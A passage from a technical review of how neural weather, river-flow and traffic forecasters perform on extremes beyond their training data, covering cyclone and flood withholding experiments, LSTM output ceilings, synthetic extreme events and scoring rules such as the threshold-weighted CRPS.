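| Total cost if each missed error costs 5 | 238 | 169 |
| Total cost if each missed error costs 10 | 288 | 319 |

The high threshold is better if a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless fallback, and the low one is better if it does ten times as much. If the system can estimate the probability *p* of a large error, it should fall back when *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless fallback. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the system should fall back whenever *p* is above about 9%.

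Lopes Gerum and colleagues work through a similar decision for a road authority before a football game in Chicago. Measures to ease congestion cost $2,000. There is a 57% chance of moderate congestion, which would cost $2,000, and a 10% chance of severe congestion, which would cost $10,000. The expected cost of doing nothing is therefore $2,140, so the authority acts. This assumes that the measures prevent all the congestion. If they prevented only 90% of the cost, they would save $1,926 and would not be worthwhile. If the chance of severe congestion were 8% and that of moderate congestion 59%, the expected cost of doing nothing would be $1,980, and the authority would not act. An error of two percentage points in the probability of severe congestion is enough to reverse the decision, and average coverage would not reveal it.

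A fallback is useful only if it does better than the network in the conditions that trigger it. In Wang and colleagues' test, the historical lookup was only slightly more accurate than the foundation models in transitions, with an MAE of 9.47 mph against 9.72–9.99 in Los Angeles and 11.05 against 11.04–11.33 in the Bay Area. But its intervals contained the actual speed about 82% of the time, against 55–80% for the uncorrected models. Switching to it would therefore give an operator a more reliable range, but not a much better estimate of the speed.

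Abstaining has a different drawback. If the forecaster in the opening example issued no forecasts in congestion, its coverage would rise to 92%, but the traffic manager would have no forecast when it would be most useful. Studies that allow abstention should therefore report how often the system abstains in each regime and its coverage on the forecasts it makes.

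## Cyclones and floods withheld from the training data

Comparing a forecaster's errors in rare and common conditions can't separate the effect of scarce data from chance. A cleaner test is to remove one regime from the training data, retrain the network and test it on that regime. A second network is trained on the same number of examples, including that regime. Both are tested on the same events, so chance affects them equally, and any gap between their errors comes from the missing regime.

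In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 atmospheric variables from around the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each forecast back in as the next input extends the prediction to several days. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

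### Removing strong cyclones from the record

Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every global weather map from 1979–2015 that had a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This is roughly equivalent to removing all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest of five classes. They compared five training sets.

| Training set | Maps removed | Share of all maps |
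|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0% |
| Random removal | Random maps without strong cyclones | 25% |
| No strong cyclones | All with strong tropical cyclones | 25% |
| None in the western Pacific | Those with strong cyclones there | about 13% |
| None in the North Atlantic | Those with strong cyclones there | about 2% |

The random-removal set is the control. It is as small as the set without strong cyclones and has the same mix of seasons, but it keeps all the strong cyclones. The researchers trained five networks from different random starts on each set, 25 in total, and each network took about a week to train on four processors. They tested the networks on the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which they treat as Category 5. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

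In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's pressure dropped to about 960 hPa in ERA5. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and random-removal networks fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days.

The other storms showed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks predicted normal strengthening at first, then almost none as the storm approached the lowest tropical pressure in their training data. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken, even though their input already showed a stronger cyclone than any in their training data. Networks trained on the full data and networks trained with a random quarter removed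 forecast Category 5 storms about equally well, so the poor forecasts were not caused by having less data.

Five networks, each run from 51 starting conditions, produced 255 forecasts, and none predicted a Category 5 storm. Their agreement would have falsely reassured a forecaster on duty. Sun and colleagues write that the network confidently predicts mild conditions as a catastrophe approaches. When all the networks share this error, disagreement between their forecasts is an unreliable warning. Across all 20 storms, a few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

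Standard scores would not have revealed the problem either. The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 cyclones. They also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare.

### Which other storms helped

The training set without strong cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, but they came from storms outside the tropics and didn't help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds are near its centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and very low pressure there can coincide with light winds. The training data therefore included the low pressures, but not together with the winds and other conditions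 that accompany them in a tropical cyclone. A monitor that checked each pressure reading against the worldwide training range would not have flagged anything.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast that every Category 5 storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the full networks on 3 of the 13 storms tested there. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also recovered much of the lost skill in that ocean. Neither group matched the full networks overall, possibly because their training data contained fewer strong storms.

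Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from ignoring physics. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone nearly satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre and about 20 degrees from the equator, the surface must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. The ERA5 storms obey this balance. Forecasts from the full networks and from those without strong cyclones both broke it within about 200 km of the centre, to a similar degree. Since the full networks forecast strong storms well anyway, the missing balance doesn't explain the others' failure, and enforcing it might not help them.

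The experiment covers one network and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train, and they expect similar results from other networks that learn to step the weather forward in the same way. That is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining those networks. Some other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Dubai's record rainfall

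The transfer between oceans suggests that a local record may still fall within a global forecaster's training distribution. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, a second study by the same group (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), examined a real case, the April 2024 rainfall in Dubai. ERA5 shows that an average of 60 mm fell in 12 hours over a box 100 km wide around the city. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

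GraphCast, a graph neural network for global weather, forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another network trained on ERA5, got the timing and location right five days ahead but predicted less than 33 mm. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review that cites a later version of the study, reports that a third network, AIFS, also forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead. The physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also did fairly well.

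According to the Dubai study, a network could forecast such an event by learning from weaker storms in the same place (*extrapolation*) or from storms elsewhere that work in the same way and are at least as strong (*translocation*). The researchers searched the training data between 20 and 50 degrees north for storms of the same type as Dubai's and found many that had brought at least as much rain. The wind and humidity at Dubai were each high but not unprecedented. Their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture northwards, was new for Dubai but not for the northern hemisphere.

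The researchers also measured which parts of the input map influenced GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. They take this as support for translocation, but the support is weak, because using distant weather as an input to one forecast differs from having learned from distant storms. GraphCast applies the same learned parameters everywhere, so what it learned from storms in Florida could apply in Dubai even if no forecast used distant inputs. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms elsewhere would be a direct test, but the researchers judged it too expensive. FuXi's underestimate shows that having such storms in the training data isn't enough to ensure an accurate forecast.

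The study found no evidence of extrapolation, and GraphCast did poorly on the heaviest rainfall in the hemisphere, such as a storm that brought 90 mm to Florida in December 2023. The researchers attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail.

Squared error also encourages blurred forecasts, because it favours the mean of the possible outcomes. If 90 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring areas, and each is equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 45 mm for both, which halves the peak. Training on more such storms would not change that unless it helped the network predict where the rain would fall.

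### Floods larger than any in training

Hydrologists have run similar tests on networks that predict a river's flow from rainfall, temperature and the features of its basin, the land that drains into it. They describe a flood's rarity by its return period. A 100-year flood, for example, has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained LSTMs on data from US rivers, leaving out the floods with high return periods. They then compared the LSTMs with two established hydrological models, which calculate flow from equations for how a basin stores and releases water. On the most extreme floods, the LSTM was more accurate than one of these models and only slightly less accurate than the other.

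This result looks better than the cyclone result, but the two tests remove different things. A return period is specific to one river, so even if the researchers remove the rare floods of every river, the training data can still contain larger flows relative to basin size, from rivers in wetter or steeper places. Floods of that size would be missing locally but present elsewhere in the dataset, like the Dubai rainfall.

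Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and compared the LSTM with a hybrid model, which combines a neural network with hydrological equations. The LSTM did very well overall, but the hybrid was slightly better on the most extreme floods. The distribution of the LSTM's highest predictions ended abruptly, with no tail.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) investigated the cut-off in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They point out that nobody would deliberately leave known floods out of a working model, so they kept all the floods in the training data and made the test rainfall more extreme. They trained five LSTMs on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss basins. They then replaced the rainfall on 201 very wet days in 25 basins with the amounts engineers use to design infrastructure, with return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years.

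The researchers measured river flow in millimetres per day, the depth of water if a day's flow were spread over the whole basin. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm/day. The LSTMs never predicted more than 60 mm/day, even when the input was 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

### Why an LSTM has a maximum output

The cap follows from two of the network's equations. An LSTM stores information in cell states *c*, one for each hidden unit. Unit *j* passes on

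*h*ⱼ = *o*ⱼ × tanh(*c*ⱼ),

where the output gate *o*ⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The function tanh approaches 1 for large inputs and −1 for large negative ones, so *h*ⱼ always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the rainfall. A linear output layer then adds up the units:

*ŷ* = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ.

Each term is largest when *h*ⱼ is close to 1 for a positive weight or −1 for a negative one, so

*ŷ* < *b* + Σ |*w*ⱼ|.

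The right-hand side is fixed once training ends. With three units, weights of 10, −6 and 4 and a *b* of 5, the prediction can never reach 25. It will usually stay well below 25, because getting close would require all three units to be near their limits at once. If the units are at 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, the prediction is 20.2.

For the Swiss LSTMs, this theoretical ceiling averaged 73 mm/day. Flows were higher than that on 66 days in the training data, so this failure affects floods that were rare in training as well as those absent from it. Training could have raised the ceiling by making the weights larger, but this would have reduced an ordinary squared-error loss very little. Those 66 days make up about 0.01% of the data, so missing them all by 50 mm/day would add only 0.25 to the average squared error. Baste and colleagues also suggest other possible causes, such as noisy measurements and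 the different way water runs off during extreme rain, but they could not tell which mattered most.

The gates explain why predictions stopped at 60 mm/day instead of 73. Each day, the cell state becomes

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ.

The forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* lie between 0 and 1, and the new information *g* lies between −1 and 1. One day of rain, however heavy, therefore adds less than 1 to a cell state. A unit that starts at zero can reach at most tanh(1) = 0.76 after one day and tanh(2) = 0.96 after two. In the experiments, a larger share of units came close to their limits in three-day storms than in one-day storms. In most one-day storms, the input gate blocked the extra rain or the forget gate discarded much of what the cell already held.

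The effect was strongest in the three basins with the highest flows. Rainfall was 39% higher for the 300-year event than for the 50-year event, but the flow predicted by the LSTMs was only 6% higher. Hydrologists would expect at least a proportional rise, because wet ground absorbs less of each additional millimetre of rain.

Baste and colleagues also tried a loss that gave extra weight to the largest error. This raised the theoretical ceiling from 73 to 110 mm/day, but the highest prediction for the three basins rose only from 60 to 63 mm/day. With a newer gate design that doesn't limit the input gate in the same way, the highest prediction was 52 mm/day, because that design needs other limits to keep training stable.

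An LSTM can still predict an extreme flood well if the upper limit on its predictions is high enough. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM using 15-minute data extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey's 2017 flood in Texas, although its training data were mostly low flows.

### Hybrid models

The hybrid model in the Swiss study uses an LSTM to set the parameters of 16 versions of a simple hydrological model, then averages their results. Each version tracks water through a series of stores and conserves it, so rain that enters must flow out, evaporate or remain in storage. Many of the stores release a fixed share of their contents. If a store releases half its water each day, 100 mm produces 50 mm of outflow and 200 mm produces 100 mm. The LSTM still saturates, which stops the parameters from changing, but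 the flow keeps rising with the rain.

In the three basins, the hybrid's predicted flow rose by 51% when rainfall rose by 39%. Its highest prediction was 144 mm/day, below the 183 mm/day in the training data. On the 201 chosen test days with their actual rainfall, the hybrid was less accurate than the LSTMs, with an RMSE of 1.22 mm/day compared with 1.08. The experiment shows that the hybrid responds more plausibly to the artificial rainfall, but its accuracy there can't be checked because no one has observed what these rivers would do under it. The researchers changed only the rainfall, so some of its combinations with the original temperature and sunshine may not have made physical sense.

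The benefit seems to come more from the structure of the stores than from conserving water. According to Baste and colleagues, Frame and colleagues' results indicate that conservation alone is not enough. Another hybrid, *QDeepGR4J* (2025), combines a different hydrological model with neural networks. It captured extreme flows well but sometimes overestimated them, causing false alarms.

Weather forecasters combine the two approaches by feeding a neural network's forecast of large-scale weather into a detailed physics-based model of one region. According to the 2026 review, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall in the North China floods of July 2023 from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. The 3-day figure came from the same regional model driven by a conventional global forecast. Since the regional model calculated the extreme rainfall in both cases, the improvement came from the network's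 better forecast of the surrounding weather.

### Learning from many rivers

*Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) argues that hydrologists should train one network on many different basins. A flood that would be unprecedented on one river may be ordinary on another. The network also receives fixed facts about each basin, such as its slope, soil and average rainfall, so it can learn which rivers respond alike. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) reported that such a network was more accurate in basins absent from its training data than leading hydrological models were in basins used to calibrate them.

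Baste and colleagues' experiments show how far this raises the cap. All flows in the table are in mm/day.

| Hidden units | Basins in training | Largest flow in training | Theoretical ceiling | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Adding 531 US basins raised the highest prediction by 40% for the small network and 45% for the large one. Quadrupling the number of hidden units helped less, even though the networks trained with the added basins received fewer kinds of input. But the largest network's highest prediction was well below the largest flow it had trained on.

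Training on strong events from other places helped both the river networks and FourCastNet. In the cyclone experiment, it helped only when the events had similar causes, and deep storms outside the tropics made no difference. The same probably applies to rivers, where training on snowmelt floods may do little to help a network predict floods from cloudbursts, though the Swiss study did not test this. Adding data from more places can therefore fill local gaps, but it can't supply an event stronger than any of its kind anywhere in the record.

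### Cyclones that are rare but present

Most neural forecasters in use were trained on some strong cyclones, and their results are much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with neural networks that also produce many possible forecasts. The test covered 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (119 km/h), the threshold for Category 1. Each forecast ran for 15 days and had about 50 members.

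For the 125 storms of 2021–2023, the neural forecasters had a modest lead over the physics-based ensemble. Google DeepMind's GenCast forecast the tracks better than the ensemble for 68% of the storms that met the scoring criteria, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 for 58%. For 2025, the researchers tested versions of GenCast and FGN, a newer DeepMind network, trained further on ECMWF's operational data. FGN beat the ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast on 78%.

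The track score measures how densely an ensemble's predicted positions cluster around the storm's true position. It is the negative logarithm of that density, averaged over time, so lower is better. FGN averaged 12.13 and the physics-based ensemble 13.06, a difference of 0.93. FGN therefore typically put about 2.5 times as much probability near the true position (e^0.93 ≈ 2.5).

The score counts only ensemble members that produced a recognisable version of the storm, and the researchers left out 12 of the 53 storms of 2025 because too few members did. This selection probably doesn't explain FGN's lead, because 79% of its members contained the storm, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble. But the study included only cyclones that formed, so it can't show how often the systems predicted storms that never appeared.

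FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds for roughly the first half of the forecast period or longer, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Both networks' ensembles also had calibration errors. Anyone using these networks for evacuation decisions would have had better forecasts of a storm's path than of its strength.

The weak winds may come from ERA5 rather than from a shortage of strong cyclones. The networks did most of their training on ERA5, which understates cyclones' maximum winds. Even after extra training on operational data, their wind speeds stayed closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational data. A network that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will repeat its errors, and a longer ERA5 record wouldn't help. The study can't confirm this explanation because it didn't train networks with and without ERA5.

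The networks did keep a realistic link between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. Matching this correlation is a looser requirement than the gradient-wind balance that FourCastNet violated. A forecast can rank storms correctly by both measures while making all of them too weak.

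Chalumeau and colleagues see their results as evidence that neural networks don't generally fail on extremes. That is fair for storms like those in the training data, since their 178 cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5 and the networks had trained on decades of such storms. The results therefore don't conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding about storms stronger than any of their kind in training. Networks also don't always predict cyclone tracks better than physics-based models do. In *TCBench*, a benchmark published in January 2026 that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, the US physics-based ensemble beat the neural ensembles tested, though the benchmark used different networks, seasons and scores.

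### Making extremes that the record lacks

Giving more weight to rare examples can't help when the training data has none, so Sun and colleagues suggest adding synthetic ones. A direct test would add artificial Category 5 cyclones to the training set that excludes strong cyclones and check whether forecasts of real storms improve. Three recent studies instead cover the earlier step of generating realistic extremes.

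Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for small changes in the initial weather that would have made it far worse. They used NeuralGCM, a global model that combines physical equations with a learned correction. Because a computer can differentiate it, they could calculate how each change at the start would affect the outcome and adjust the start step by step. The search minimises

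(*x* − *g*)² + *αC* + *βD*,

where *x* measures the depth of the storm at a chosen place and time and *g* is an extreme target. *C* is the size of the changes to the initial weather and *D* penalises abrupt changes in the first hour.

They applied this to Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. After 1,000 steps, the altered Fiona turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. When the penalty on initial changes was five times as large, Fiona's pressure fell only to about 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially to a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane.

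The method shows that such a storm is possible in the model but not how likely it is. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to it. The trough was about as cold as the record for the time of year at two weather stations in Virginia. The grid used in the search is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. When the researchers reran the altered starting conditions on a finer grid, the storm was slightly weaker, at 929 hPa.

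Rare-event sampling does provide probabilities. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), a neural network guides a physics-based climate model towards extreme heat waves:

1. The climate model starts 400 simulations.
2. At set times, the network forecasts how each one will develop.
3. The method copies the simulations that are heading towards a heat wave and ends some of the others.
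4. Each copy gets a smaller weight, so that the final probabilities are correct.

For example, if a simulation splits in two, each copy counts for half. A heat wave that appears after five such splits counts 1/32 as much as one in an ordinary simulation.

With 400 simulations, the method estimated return periods of up to 50,000 years for heat waves in France and the US Midwest, and its estimates agreed with those from 50,000 ordinary simulations. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only for return periods of up to about 50 years. For the rarest events, the method was up to about 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, although precision for France improved by a factor of only 10 to 25.

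The network, trained on 100 years of simulated weather, gave wrong return periods when it generated the heat waves by itself, even for events expected about once a decade. It could still guide the sampling because it only had to rank the simulations, while the climate model produced the heat waves. Lancelin and colleagues used a simplified climate model to be able to check the answers, but did not test how well its extremes match those of the real atmosphere.

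In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained StormGen's neural network on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. The network takes the first hours of a storm and a description of the desired storm, such as its duration and peak intensity, and generates the remaining hours. The researchers withheld from training the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

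For Harvey, StormGen generated 64 continuations from one hour of rainfall at about the time the hurricane reached land. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, 60% above the reference value of 168 mm, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, the opposite of FourCastNet's error. Overestimates are safer when engineers are testing flood defences, but they would distort an estimate of how often such floods occur.

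Tsao and colleagues conclude that StormGen can extrapolate to some extent beyond its training data. Their test was easier than the cyclone test in two ways. The researchers instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the weather alone. They also removed extreme combinations of duration and intensity from the training data, which could still contain very long storms and very intense ones separately.

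Another test checked whether extra storms fill gaps in a short record. Adding synthetic storms to 12 historical ones raised the share of later flood responses with a close match from 72% to 97%. But these synthetic storms were altered versions of historical storms, used as stand-ins for StormGen's output, so the gain can't be credited to StormGen.

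## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind: how scoring changes the verdict

Weather breaks local records somewhere every year, so researchers can test a forecaster on unprecedented values without retraining it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* and concluded that neural forecasters extrapolate badly. Two papers from October 2026 reported nearly the opposite for newer neural forecasters, and much of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast.

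### Records set in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared three neural forecasters, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. A cell set a heat record if its temperature exceeded every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, so an unusually warm January day could count. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record covers one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records.

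Across all 2020 weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three neural forecasters beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The forecasts available for 2018 showed the same pattern. HRES also stayed ahead when the researchers kept only the largest exceedance per cell and month, which reduces repetition over time but not between neighbouring cells.

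The neural forecasts were too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too weak in record wind. In forecasts made two days ahead, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind. The neural forecasters also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they behave as if they had an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit. The river LSTMs' ceiling follows from their equations, but this cap was inferred from the pattern of errors, which a forecaster without a cap can also produce.

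### Why an ideal average falls short on record days

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single value. Training on squared error pushes that value towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible future. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 41 °C. If the local record is 42 °C, about 16% of such days will break it, but the forecast will never show a record.

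Selecting the days that turned out hottest makes the same forecast look biased.

| Days selected | Share of all days | Their average temperature | Shortfall of the 41 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 42 °C | 16% | 42.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 2.3% | 43.4 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.3 °C | 3.3 °C |

The shortfall grows by about 0.9 °C for each extra degree, even though this forecast is the best possible average and has no cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), one of the two October papers, proves in general that, for a given state of knowledge, an ideal mean forecast always falls short on average when counting only outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold can't reduce the shortfall. Real comparisons pool many places and dates, so their curves may be less regular.

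*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can also reward a bad forecaster. In its simulation, the outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a perfect forecaster can predict a third of that variance. An "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

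The effect is smaller when the weather is more predictable. In this simulation, an ideal mean forecast falls short, on average, by the outcome multiplied by the unpredictable share of the variance. For an outcome of 3, the shortfall is 2 when two thirds of the variance is unpredictable, but only 0.15 when 5% is. Much of the variation in temperature is predictable two days ahead, so selection may explain only part of the shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found for that lead time.

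The researchers knew that selecting cases by their outcome can bias the comparison. They also reported errors over all weather, plotted false alarms against missed records, and compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES did better in the tests on records. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the bias because the forecast is known before the outcome. However, the result can still depend on which dataset supplies the true temperature.

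### Scores that count false alarms

A fair score for extremes has to include the days when nothing extreme happened. The Brier score does this for a yes-or-no event. It is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Van Velthoven and colleagues use the example of a local record of 40 °C and a bell-curve forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecast gives an 84% chance of a record. Its Brier score is 0.03 if the temperature breaks the record and 0.71 if it doesn't.

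The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes beyond the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes this into account by adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the observed temperature *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the forecast and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

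The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the part above a threshold *t*, such as the record:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

For cold records, the integral covers the values below the threshold instead. The table compares three forecasts for the 40 °C record, with scores in °C. The last column gives the average score if the temperature really follows the 41 °C bell curve.

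| Forecast | Score if it reaches 43 °C | Score if it reaches 38 °C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Bell curve, mean 44 °C | 0.60 | 3.44 | 2.37 |
| Exactly 39 °C, no uncertainty | 3.00 | 0 | 1.08 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better on the 43 °C day, but the honest one scores better over all days because the exaggerated forecast is penalized heavily for false alarms. The honest forecast scores 0.60 at both 38 °C and 39.9 °C, since only the probability it gave to temperatures above the record counts. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score also restored the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

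The score is the same for forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so analysts still need the ordinary CRPS. It also tends to fall as the threshold rises, because less of the curve counts. Researchers therefore usually report a skill score, the percentage by which one forecaster's average score is lower than another's.

A good score does not guarantee that the stated probabilities are right. Tail calibration checks them for extremes in two parts:

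- Extremes should happen as often as forecast, so the number observed should match the sum of the forecast probabilities.
- When the threshold is passed, the size of the excess should match the forecast. For an outcome *y* above the threshold *t*, the analyst calculates (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)), and over many events these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In the example, 100 such forecasts should be followed by about 84 records, half of them above 41.2 °C. For 43 °C the value is 0.97, so only 3% of the records should be hotter than that. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) constructs a forecast that is calibrated overall but not in the tail. Traffic intervals can likewise have the right average coverage but fail in jams. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposes adding a penalty for poor tail calibration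 to the training loss.

### The heat records of 2022

The other October paper, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), compared two neural ensembles with a physics-based one. The neural forecasters, which produce many possible futures, were WeatherNext 2 with 64 members and WeatherGen with 56. These are operational versions of FGN and GenCast, which had done well on cyclone tracks. The physics-based forecast was ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. Because weather services rarely issue raw output, the paper also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble that was statistically corrected using its errors in 2018 and 2019.

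All the forecasts were for temperatures over land in 2022, made from 12 hours to five days ahead. The researchers scored them against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. The table shows how much each forecaster improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for forecasts made three days ahead.

| | Temperatures above the 90th percentile | Record heat |
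|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 23% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 16% | 21% |
| Corrected physics-based ensemble | 11% | 14% |

The neural forecasters' advantage held steady or grew as the threshold approached the old record. If their forecasts were capped near that record, the advantage would be expected to shrink. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, which also reflects intensity, WeatherNext 2 had an advantage of 22–24% at every threshold.

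In the tail calibration results, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. The physics-based ensemble's members were too similar to one another. At short lead times their spread was only 65–70% of the typical error, and observed temperatures were higher than every member's forecast much more often than lower than all of them. The corrected ensemble instead predicted about 39% more records than occurred.

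Across lead times, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. These percentages are less reliable than the scores because they include only days that turned out to be records, so a forecaster can lower its percentage by forecasting temperatures that are too high. For the corrected ensemble, the figure was just 9–16%, partly because it forecast too many records. Larger ensembles also have a slight advantage because they are more likely to include a very hot member.

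In the July 2022 London heatwave, for example, every physics-based ensemble member predicted too low a temperature at 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the neural forecasts still gave substantial probability to values near the observed one. The neural advantage varied by region. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's improvement was 31–32% in Asia, but WeatherGen's was 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

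### Further beyond the record

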